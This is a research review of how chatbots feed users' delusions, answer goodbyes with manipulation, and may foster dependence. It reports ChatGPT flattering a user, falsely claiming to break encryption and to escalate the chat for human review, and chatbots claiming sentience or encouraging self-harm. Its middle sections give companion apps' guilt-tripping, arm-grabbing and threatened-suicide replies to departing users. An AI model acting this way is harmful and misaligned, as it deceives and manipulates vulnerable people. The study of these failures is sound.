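Agreement can do much more damage when the user's idea is a delusion. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examined the chat histories of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or whose families said so. Many came from a support group called the Human Line Project, and journalists referred others. About half had developed pseudoscientific theories, and about half discussed at length whether the AI was conscious. One believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

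The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 labels, such as "the user expresses romantic interest" and "the chatbot claims to be sentient". They then used a Google model to score how well each label fitted each of the 391,562 messages, given the three messages before it. On a test set of 560 message-and-label pairs, the model's results matched the majority view of human raters 78% of the time. But it applied labels too freely, and the raters rejected 39% of the ones it gave in that test, so the percentages below are rough and may be too high.

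The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and claimed or implied sentience in 21.2%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. The increase in sentience claims matters more for the question of who leads, because a chatbot that answers "I love you" by claiming to have feelings has introduced an idea the user hadn't expressed.

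These are also the two kinds of message that predicted much longer conversations. Declarations of love may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely both to declare love and to keep writing. The paper allows for either direction.

The choice of people adds to the problem. All 19 reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the study has no comparison group. Thousands of others may exchange affectionate messages with a chatbot and come to no harm. People who still believe their delusions are probably missing too, because they have little reason to join a support group. Michigan Public (2026) describes a man called James who still thought he had to rescue his chatbot when he read a newspaper article about someone else's delusion. He contacted the group only after recognising himself in the article. In addition, two people's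 logs contain nearly half of the messages.

### Who keeps a delusion going?

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 people in the same project to estimate how far each side influenced the other. They labelled every message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. In their model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades as the conversation continues. After *t* turns by the party being influenced, what remains is

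influence = β × e^(−λt)

where β is the initial strength and λ is how fast it fades. The half-life, the number of turns it takes for the influence to halve, is ln 2/λ. Strength is in log-odds, so an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7.

| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Average across the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
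| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot, but this effect faded quickly, and after a little over two turns the chatbot's effect on the user was larger. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest influence, averaging 1.09, which roughly tripled the odds that its next message would also be delusional.

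A chatbot that only followed the user would return to reality as soon as the user did, but these chatbots seem to have continued the story they had helped to write. That fits how language models work, since a model produces each message by continuing the whole conversation, including its own earlier messages.

The estimates don't prove that either side caused the other's beliefs. A model in which the chatbot influenced the user fitted the logs much better than one in which it didn't, but with 390,000 messages even weak patterns are easy to detect. If a user and a chatbot spend an evening discussing a faster-than-light engine, delusional messages from either will predict more from both, simply because the subject hasn't changed. A proper experiment would mean trying to induce delusions in people, which would be unethical.

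### Allan Brooks and the new mathematics

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi after his son showed him a video about it. Over the next three weeks, he spent 300 hours talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had made a discovery that could take down the internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the full transcript. His *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) reports that ChatGPT also led Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands and that signals from his future self showed he couldn't die. Adler's analysis, DT Next's account and an excerpt in Futurism together show how Brooks and ChatGPT each moved the story forward.

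| What Brooks did | What ChatGPT did |
|---|---|
| Remarked that science seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world | Called this "incredibly insightful" |
| Suggested a vague idea about mathematics and time | Called it "revolutionary" |
| Asked for help naming the theory | Settled on "chronoarithmics" with him and offered to start on its principles |
| Asked for proof | Ran simulations and falsely reported that it had broken standard encryption |
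| Accepted the result | Told him to warn people, and drafted the messages |
| Wrote to security experts and government agencies, and got almost no reply | Put the silence down to how serious the findings were, and said that surveillance was "now probable" |

At first Brooks supplied the ideas and ChatGPT expanded on them. By the time ChatGPT was telling him whom to warn, it had taken the task initiative and he was carrying out its plan. Each reply had made the previous claim a little bigger, and once Brooks believed he could break the world's encryption, he had an obvious duty to warn someone. ChatGPT didn't need a hidden goal for this to happen.

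Brooks had left school without graduating and found the praise hard to believe, so he asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the discovery was real. It reassured him every time. Adler later checked 200 of ChatGPT's messages using automated tests that OpenAI had helped to develop. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that more than 85% showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Adler told Fortune OpenAI had tools able to detect this behavior but had not connected them to its safety systems. Zeff says it is unclear whether OpenAI was running the tools at the time.

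Brooks stopped believing in his discovery after he asked Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero. Gemini may not have been the more sceptical model, because when the New York Times gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the middle of Brooks's conversation, both carried on much as ChatGPT had. Brooks had given Gemini the whole story in a single message, so it had no weeks of earlier praise to stay consistent with. This fits Mehta and colleagues' finding. Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million, so ChatGPT had written over nine-tenths of the text it was continuing.

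ChatGPT kept telling Brooks what he wanted to hear even after he stopped believing it. When he said OpenAI needed to know what had happened, ChatGPT claimed to have escalated the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't do this. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI himself, and the first personal reply he received explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him.

Other things may have contributed to Brooks's beliefs. His best friend was taken in too, and Brooks was using more cannabis than usual. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but Brooks's own therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

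*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a clearer medical case. A student with no personal or family history of mental illness used ChatGPT intensely for eight weeks and became convinced that he could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market, a belief ChatGPT consistently reinforced. He spent time in a psychiatric ward, and seven months after leaving it he had no symptoms and a full-time job. Østergaard thinks the case supports the view that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The case is suggestive, but a first episode of mania often comes at that age, and mania can itself make someone write to a chatbot all night.

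### When should a chatbot disagree?

The main objection to chatbots that disagree or change the subject is that this is paternalistic, because it interferes with people's choices for their own good. Adults are entitled to hold odd beliefs and to stay upset after an argument, and few would want an AI company to decide which of their ideas are healthy.

The objection has little force in Brooks's case, because he asked for an honest opinion and telling him the truth would have been doing what he asked. It is also weaker when the user has quarrelled with someone, because that person has a stake in the outcome too. A chatbot that has heard only one side shouldn't declare the user right or wrong. But it can ask how the other person might see things, which was rare in the sycophantic replies, and leave the user to decide whether to apologise.

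Disagreement in general restricts people less than the objection suggests. A user who hears "I don't think this works, and here is how you could check" can still do anything they could do before. Refusing to help, or substituting something else without telling them, restricts them more, as Yang's experiment with investors showed.

A harder case is someone who is deluded and hasn't asked for an opinion. Mehta and colleagues cite clinical work suggesting that contradicting delusions often fails. Gemini's blunt answer worked for Brooks, but he already had doubts and had sought a second opinion. Mehta and colleagues also warn that software can mistake religious belief, fiction or a joke for delusion, and that automatic labels could stigmatise people or lead to more surveillance.

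Mistakes of this kind would be common even with a good detector, because delusions are rare. Suppose one user in 1,000 is delusional, and a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 999. A gentle question would do the 999 little harm, but locking their accounts would be unacceptable. The chatbot's response should therefore be milder when the evidence of delusion is weaker.

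Several proposals are mild in this sense. Adler suggests encouraging people to start new chats more often, since OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards weaken in long ones. Brooks's experience with Gemini supports this. However, ChatGPT's memory can carry the old story into a new chat, so a temporary chat would be better. Companies could also have a second model judge an extraordinary claim without seeing the conversation that led to it, which is roughly what Brooks did by hand. According to DT Next, Anthropic is trying to get Claude to treat users' theories critically and to express concern if it detects grandiose thoughts or shifts in mood.

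Changing the subject makes sense when the subject is causing harm, as when Day interrupted a user's spiral of complaints. But it doesn't correct a false belief, and a chatbot that does it without saying why is steering the conversation towards a goal the user doesn't know about. It would be more honest for the chatbot to say that the conversation seems to be making things worse and suggest a break.

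*Delusional Spirals* goes further and recommends that general chatbots not express romantic or platonic interest in users or misrepresent themselves as sentient. Some adults enjoy such conversations and know they are talking to a chatbot, so a ban on affection would take away something they value. The case against claims of sentience is stronger, because they mislead people about what they are talking to. The paper recognises that such claims have a place in fiction, but one participant began by writing a screenplay with the chatbot and fell in love with a character.

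When someone's life is at risk, protecting them matters more than avoiding paternalism. The logs contained 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts towards others, the chatbots encouraged them in about a third of cases, according to the paper's chart. Many participants went through repeated crises, so the researchers doubt that giving out a helpline number is enough. They suggest that trained responders could read flagged chats and join the conversation. Strangers would then read some of the most private things people write, including in chats the software had flagged by mistake.

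## What happens when a user tries to end the conversation?

A user who dislikes where a conversation is going can always close the window, which Yun and colleagues described as control that the user keeps. But some people say goodbye first, as they would to a friend, and this gives the chatbot another turn. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), 11% to 20% of companion app users said goodbye, depending on the dataset, and on some apps more than half did after longer conversations. An app that makes money from engagement has a reason to use that extra turn to keep the user talking.

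### How companion apps answer a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) examines how chatbots reply when a user says goodbye. De Freitas and two colleagues collected 200 replies from each of six companion apps. In each test conversation, they sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" after four exchanges and recorded the reply. Two people then judged whether each reply was manipulative and sorted the manipulative ones into six types.

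| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing the user with questions | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "By the way I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
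| Holding the user back | "No, you're not going", after describing grabbing the user's arm | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as if the user had not sent it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

Manipulative replies made up 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The average for these five apps is 37%, the figure usually quoted, although Futurism earlier reported 43%. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on mental health and produced no manipulative replies. Including it lowers the average to 31%.

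Flourish shows that a companion app doesn't have to answer goodbyes this way, but the other apps' rates don't show that companies instructed their chatbots to try to keep users from leaving. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character that someone wrote as a jealous lover will probably answer a goodbye jealously. Training for engagement is another possible cause, but Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though its maker has published its method of training chatbots to prolong conversations.

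Some of these replies are also fairly innocent. A host might say "leaving already?" to a guest as a compliment. Even without any replies of that type, about a quarter of the five apps' answers would still count as manipulative. A polite host would also let the guest go after a second goodbye, but the researchers recorded only the first reply to each goodbye, so we don't know whether the apps would have done the same.

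### Do people stay?

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each person then sent a goodbye chosen from a list. Jessie answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of five tactics (all except ignoring the goodbye). A button to end the conversation appeared, but people could stay for up to ten more minutes.

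| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Average messages they sent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "…before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complaining that it hadn't had an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

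Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer. The Harvard Gazette reports increases of up to 14-fold, but the multiple is that large mainly because people who got a friendly goodbye wrote almost nothing afterwards. The most effective tactic kept people about 80 seconds longer.

Manipulation may not explain all of that. The friendly goodbye wished people a calm and peaceful day, which needs no answer, whereas the tactics all invited one. A harmless question about the person's evening plans might also have kept them talking, but no group received one. The participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have been in less of a hurry than someone who had their own reason to leave. They may also have been in more of a hurry, since they had already done the work they were being paid for.

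A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested only the promise of "one more thing". It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't seem to depend on much of a relationship with the chatbot. The same team ran both experiments, and the supporting evidence from other researchers, discussed below, comes from users' accounts rather than experiments.

### Curious, angry or just polite

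The researchers considered four feelings that might explain why people stayed. Enjoyment was the benign explanation, because an app that makes the conversation more fun gives people something they want. The other three were responses to particular tactics. Hinting at "one more thing" withholds information, which makes people curious. Trying to stop someone from leaving threatens their freedom, and the resulting reactance (the urge to resist) may make them stay to argue. Pleading might make them feel guilty.

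Participants rated all four feelings after chatting. The researchers checked whether each tactic changed a feeling, and whether people who felt it more strongly stayed longer or wrote more. Curiosity helped explain the effect of "one more thing". For every tactic, anger helped explain the extra messages but not the extra time, which suggests that angry people wrote a quick protest and left. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effect. In the second experiment, "one more thing" raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment was about 57 with or without it.

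These results don't prove that curiosity made people stay, since people who stayed longer for other reasons may have remembered being more curious. The researchers also didn't ask people to rate how obliged they felt to be polite, though that obligation seems to have mattered. They read 250 conversations in which people wrote again after one of the tactics. People answered politely in 43% of them and repeated that they were leaving in 75%. One person whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Much of the extra engagement therefore came from people who were still trying to leave.

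### Does it make people want to quit the app?

In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a user's goodbye and one reply from an invented companion app, then rated whether they would consider giving up the app. Their average willingness to give it up was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 74 after the arm-grabbing, 70 after the pleading and 60 after the complaint about not getting an answer. The ratings after "You're leaving already?" (48) and "one more thing" (43) did not differ significantly from the neutral reply. The tactic that kept people longest in the earlier experiment didn't seem to put them off the app.

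De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. In his results, however, readers rated "one more thing" as more manipulative than the neutral reply, so some apparently noticed the tactic but didn't mind it enough to want to quit. Noticing may still help, because De Freitas also reports that curiosity does less to keep people in the conversation when they think the chatbot is trying to manipulate them.

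The ratings are only a rough guide to what real users would do. Participants had never used the app and judged it from a single exchange, and someone who has talked to a companion app for a year might forgive much more.

### Leaving a relationship

People who have just met Jessie have little reason to feel guilty about leaving. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people with much stronger attachments, all of whom had begun romantic relationships with chatbots as young adults. Six of the relationships had ended and ten were continuing. Thirteen of the people also shared extracts from their chats.

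Participants described chatbots that ended nearly every message with another question. One man told Grok that talking had made him feel better, which might have been a natural place to stop. Grok asked whether the feeling was warmth or relief, and offered to "sweet-talk" him for a while. When another man told ChatGPT he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would "stop talking to me altogether" once his life improved. He asked what was worrying it.

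Some people met stronger resistance when they tried to end the relationship. A woman who had used Replika during her exams decided to delete it afterwards, but its farewell "made me second-guess everything". When another woman wanted to leave a possessive companion on Character.AI, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't real, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off trying another AI relationship. The chatbot may have been staying in character, since it was playing a man from a book who had a mental illness.

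Other obstacles had less to do with the chatbot's parting messages. A man who decided to leave Kindroid went back because its companions' moving faces seemed so lifelike. A woman's AI boyfriend would "block" her after arguments, and winning him back used up her free daily messages, so she had to pay for more.

Chen and Hiniker give few details of how people left. The Replika user no longer needed support once her exams were over, and the Character.AI user had grown tired of being told what to wear. The appeals could continue after a user left. When the Replika user logged in several years later to find old chats for the study, her companion told her it had missed her.

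Guilt may matter more in relationships like these than it did with Jessie. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes Replika users who felt guilty and ashamed about "abandoning" a companion by deleting the account or leaving it idle. Some companions reportedly said they were hurt or afraid when this happened. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) reports that 11 users described human-like chatbots manipulating people into keeping up intimate relationships.

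These accounts show that such things happen, but not how often. Chen and Hiniker found some participants through their public posts about their relationships, and participants chose which chats to share. Chen and Hiniker conclude that AI companions are designed to hold on to their users. That may be true of some, but the chats don't show why the chatbots wrote what they did. The paywall is the clearest link to a company's income, though a company may also limit free messages to control its costs.

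*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which analysed discussions in five Reddit communities, reports that no major platform has deliberately designed an ending for users' relationships with its chatbots. Some Tamagotchis, digital pets from the 1990s that needed constant care, offer one model. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* points out that these pets grew up, found a partner and moved out, so the owner could stop looking after them without the pet dying.

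### Is a longer goodbye a step towards dependence?

Staying for another minute isn't dependence, though going back after deciding to leave, as the man who used Kindroid did, is closer to it. Even daily use doesn't necessarily form a strong habit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial where 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion.

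That result makes it harder to call companion chatbots inherently addictive, but clinging goodbyes may still make them more addictive. To test this, a company could give some users friendly goodbyes and others clinging ones for several months, then ask everyone to go without the app for a week. Deliberately exposing people to clinging goodbyes would be hard to justify unless the app already used them and the trial removed them for half the users.

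### General assistants and ordinary good manners

De Freitas and his colleagues audited only companion apps, so their percentages don't apply to general assistants. But six of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had romantic relationships with general assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. In early 2026, ChatGPT also used teasers that worked much like "one more thing", holding back information it could have included in the answer. The experiments suggest that such teasers could get another message from people who were ready to stop, though someone asking about a haircut may be less curious than someone talking to a companion.

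Anthropic instructs Claude Opus 4.7 not to ask a departing user to stay (*System Prompts*, 2026). Its later prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 dropped explicit rules against inviting users to continue and against repeating that the model is willing to talk, according to an automated summary published by Willison. This doesn't necessarily mean that Fable 5.1 is more likely to try to keep users talking, because Anthropic may have trained the model to follow these rules or moved them to an unpublished part of the prompt. OpenAI has added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions. These may help users who have lost track of time, but not those who have already said goodbye and need the chatbot to accept it.

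It is harder to say how warm that goodbye should be. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for chatbots, treats "Let's do it again soon!" as an uncalled-for attempt to keep people engaged, although it is polite between friends. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, allows warmth but recommends that chatbots never express jealousy, neediness or distress when someone leaves. This seems a better rule, but it would still permit a cheerful "one more thing", which kept people longest. A further rule could require chatbots to put anything useful they have to add in the goodbye itself.

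A chatbot can also have a legitimate reason to ask a question after the user says goodbye. Claude can permanently close a conversation at the user's request, and in a demonstration published by Anthropic, it first asks the user to confirm. This adds a message but protects the user from losing the conversation by mistake.

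## Does who leads affect whether people become dependent?

Suppose someone talks to a chatbot every evening, mostly answering its questions, and can't relax on nights when the app is down. The chatbot leads and the person is dependent, but these two facts could be connected in at least three ways.

The chatbot's questions may have caused the dependence, because each one gave the person a reason to write again, until an evening without the chatbot felt wrong. A chatbot that always proposes the next step in practical matters could also leave people out of practice at choosing one themselves.

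The dependence may instead have come first. Someone who already needs the chatbot has little reason to object to its questions, and someone who doubts their own judgement may want it to lead.

Or something else, such as loneliness, may have caused both. A lonely person may like being asked about their day and may also have nobody else to talk to. If so, they might become just as dependent on a chatbot that never asked questions.

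All three explanations could be true of the same person, but they call for different remedies. If the chatbot's questions cause dependence, companies could reduce it by removing them. If loneliness is the cause, removing the questions might make the person's evenings duller without reducing dependence.

People may also become dependent on a chatbot that lets them lead. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes research suggesting that chatbots are addictive partly because they grant almost any request. For example, someone who asks for a new scene with a favourite character every night is leading the conversation. The research, by Shen (2026) and others, drew on 334 Reddit entries about chatbot "addiction". People who write such entries have usually decided that they have a problem, so the entries can't show whether chatbots that let users lead cause dependence more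 or less often than ones that lead.

### Power and dependence

In 1962, the sociologist Richard Emerson proposed that one person's power over another equals the other's dependence on them:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

*Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* (Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius, 2026) applies this theory to chatbots. The fewer other sources B has for something A provides, such as company, the more B depends on A. In the paper's example, A asks B to come to a concert, but B would rather stay at home. If B goes anyway, A has power over B. B is more likely to go if A is B's only friend.

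The theory helps separate leading from having power. If a user accepts a chatbot's offer of a meal plan because they want one, the chatbot has led, but this doesn't show that it has any power over them. It does have power over a user who wants to log off but stays because it asks them to. The theory therefore fits best with the explanation in which dependence comes first. It predicts that the same closing question is more likely to keep someone talking if they have nobody else to talk to than if they have plans for the evening.

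Campos-Castillo and colleagues present an argument rather than new data, but they cite a study in which Replika users valued its support more when they had no human to rely on. They regard some dependence as normal and think it becomes harmful when people struggle to stop using a chatbot even though it is hurting them. They don't say how few alternatives a person must have before this happens.

Counting alternatives is harder with chatbots than with friends. Someone can switch from ChatGPT to Claude in a minute, so neither company has much power over them, but they may still be unable to write a report without one of the two. A companion chatbot that has stored three years of conversations has no close substitute, even if many other companion apps are available.

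The company also depends on its users, but it loses only a tiny part of its income if one leaves, while that user may lose their only confidant. Users have more power when many object at once, as they did to ChatGPT's teasers.

### Does a companion chatbot make people dependent at all?

The three-week trial that compared a companion chatbot with word games suggests that people don't often become dependent on a chatbot researchers have given them, at least in the short term. This gives a baseline for judging whether leading makes a difference. The chatbot was Replika, one of the apps that often answered goodbyes manipulatively in De Freitas's tests. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, report that 65 people from each group answered a survey four weeks after the trial ended. In the Replika group, 14 had kept using the chatbot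 after the trial and six were still using it. In the word-game group, 40 had kept playing and 26 were still playing.

This counts against the idea that most people who try companion chatbots become dependent, but it is weaker evidence about a vulnerable minority. If one user in a hundred became dependent, a group of 65 would have about an even chance of including nobody affected. The participants also hadn't sought out a companion, and the researchers were paying them. Continued use is a rough measure of dependence, since someone can play Wordle every morning for years and not mind missing a day.

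The trial offers some evidence that a study that adjusted for loneliness alone could miss a common cause. People who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40), but lonelier people did not (0.03). Loneliness and wanting company don't always go together. For example, someone may have been lonely for so long that they avoid people. However, seeing a chatbot as humanlike isn't dependence, and wanting company may be partly an effect of using a chatbot. The Replika group wanted company more than the word-game group did after one week and after two, although the difference had gone by the end.

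Anxiety about rejection could also explain a link between who leads and dependence. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people who worried about rejection in their relationships reported more problematic chatbot use. These people might also prefer a chatbot that starts conversations, because they wouldn't have to wonder whether they are welcome, but no study described here has tested this.

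Guingrich and Graziano also summarise a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues. In it, 89 people talked to a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini about personal matters for about ten minutes a day, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. Neither trial varied who led the conversation.

### A chatbot that tries to be a friend

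A larger British trial did vary the chatbot's behaviour. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The "steering" in the title refers to how the researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very friendly. The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, talked about themselves and expressed care for the person.

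The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their own emotional life or British politics. The table shows how these two choices affected people's ratings, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| What people rated | Friendlier versions, compared with colder ones | Emotional topics, compared with politics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 | +8.6 |
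| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |

The chatbot's manner affected how people saw it more than the topic did, but the topic had more effect on how much they relied on it. Reliance was measured by asking people whether they had used the chatbot's information or advice that week. This explains part of the difference in reliance, because a debate about government policy gives people less to act on than a conversation about sleeping badly.

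People with the friendlier versions were also 6.0 points sadder when each week's conversations ended. The effects were usually strongest for the moderately friendly version, and the friendliest one put some people off. At the end of the trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The friendlier and colder versions did not differ significantly on this measure, which was based on behavior rather than self-report.

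Sadness at parting doesn't by itself show that people find a chatbot hard to do without. To get closer to measuring dependence, Kirk and colleagues used a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. People rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, and four points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at parting, which the researchers used as a sign of wanting, grew over the same weeks. They classified 23.0% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their wanting had risen while their liking had fallen.

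That figure is less alarming than it seems. By the same classification, wanting rose in about 68% of people and liking fell in about 41%. If the two changes were unrelated, both would occur in about 28% of people (0.68 × 0.41), which is more than the trial found. The rise in sadness also came mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot.

The comparison between versions is better evidence, because everyone faced the same ending. For every 23 people who had a friendlier version instead of a colder one, about one more person showed the pattern. The increase was about one more for every 11 people who had a friendlier version and also talked about their emotions. So a chatbot's behaviour can probably move some people towards dependence within a month, though the trial did not check afterwards whether they found it hard to stop.

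The trial did not vary who led. Everyone chose from a menu of 25 topics, whichever version they had. The friendlier versions may have asked more questions, so some of their effect could have come from leading. But they probably also agreed with people more. In the researchers' tests, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the friendliest, though these tests covered a slightly wider range of settings than the trial. Researchers could apply Whittaker and Stenton's rules to the transcripts to check whether the chatbot controlled more turns in the friendlier versions.

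Short daily sessions are another limit. If questions and offers create dependence by keeping people talking for hours, a trial with conversations of five to ten minutes would miss most of the effect.

### Who picks the topic, and how long people stay

The trial by MIT and OpenAI came a little closer to varying who leads, though that wasn't its aim. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. People with assigned topics received a new prompt to begin with each day, so the researchers in effect chose their opening subject.

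Neither the voice nor the topic had a significant effect on dependence. This is weak evidence that choosing the opening subject makes little difference, because the prompts came from the researchers rather than ChatGPT and determined only how the conversation began. After that, ChatGPT could ask questions and make offers in every group.

The time people chose to spend with ChatGPT was a better predictor. Those who used it more tended to report more emotional dependence, more problematic use and more loneliness, and to socialise less. Guingrich and Graziano point out that these associations were small and that the trial had no group without a chatbot. People also decided how long to stay, so the results could mean that long conversations made people dependent, that dependent people stayed longer, or that lonely people were more likely both to stay longer and to become dependent.

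Heavy use is also not the same as dependence, and *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link Between Social Anxiety and Psychological Resilience* (2026) records the two separately.

### A year on Character.AI

Dependence may take longer than a month to develop. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI.

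People who had made chatbots a bigger part of their daily life at the start were more likely to be using Character.AI a year later. Neither using it mainly for companionship nor confiding in it significantly affected whether they continued. But those who had used it for companionship went on to use chatbots more intensively, so emotional ties may affect how much people use a chatbot more than whether they leave.

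Zhang and colleagues also found that people who used chatbots more at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and that those who spent less time this way had lower well-being. The estimated effect is small. Someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average at the start, and who kept using chatbots heavily as a result, would have well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later.

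Power-dependence theory suggests how this could become a vicious circle. A person who talks to a chatbot instead of friends may lose touch with some of them. With fewer alternatives, they depend on the chatbot more and see their remaining friends less. The survey results fit this account, but they would look much the same if people turned to chatbots after losing touch with friends for other reasons. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so it can't show which changed first. Nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't take part in the second survey, and they may have differed from those who did.

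The researchers asked how much people used chatbots, what they used them for, and how much they confided in them, but not who led the conversations. Someone who spends three hours a day directing an adventure story could therefore get the same intensity score as someone who spends that time answering a companion chatbot's questions.

### Attachment, addiction or neither?

Researchers also disagree about what they are looking for. Dolan describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in which Impram, Szabo and colleagues checked 12 studies of chatbots and social robots against strict psychological definitions of attachment and problematic use. In attachment theory, a person is attached to someone if they want to stay close to them, turn to them when upset, feel secure enough with them to explore the world, and are distressed when apart. Problematic use means losing control over a habit,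 letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite conflict and harm. The reviewers concluded that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies don't establish either true attachment or a distinct addiction.

That doesn't show that nobody is attached or addicted. Researchers can't detect failed attempts to stop if they don't ask people whether they have tried. Shen acknowledges critics who see too little evidence of harm to speak of chatbot addiction, but warns that real problems could also go undiagnosed. The set of 12 studies is also incomplete. The reviewers had lost the records of their original search and had to check and rebuild the list.

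Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, is similarly cautious about a larger set of papers. Of the 22 that reported original data, Yan rated 16 as lower-leverage evidence, six as moderate and none higher. One person selected and rated all the papers, so another reviewer might have rated some differently.

By these standards, the British trial measured parts of attachment, such as sadness at parting and wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions. It did not test whether people could stop. The word-game trial recorded whether people did stop, but not whether they found it hard. To measure dependence as this report defines it, researchers would have to take the chatbot away for a while and see how people managed.

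### The missing experiment

None of the trials described here varied who leads and then measured dependence, so they don't show whether a chatbot that leads makes people more dependent. To test this, researchers could give people the same chatbot with one of two sets of instructions, chosen at random. One version would let the user lead. It would answer, ask a question only when it needed a fact to answer well, and then stop. The other version would end its replies with a question or proposal, bring back earlier topics and suggest what to do next. Both would have to be equally warm, remember the same amount and disagree with users equally often. Otherwise, researchers couldn't separate the effect of leading from the effect of friendliness or flattery.

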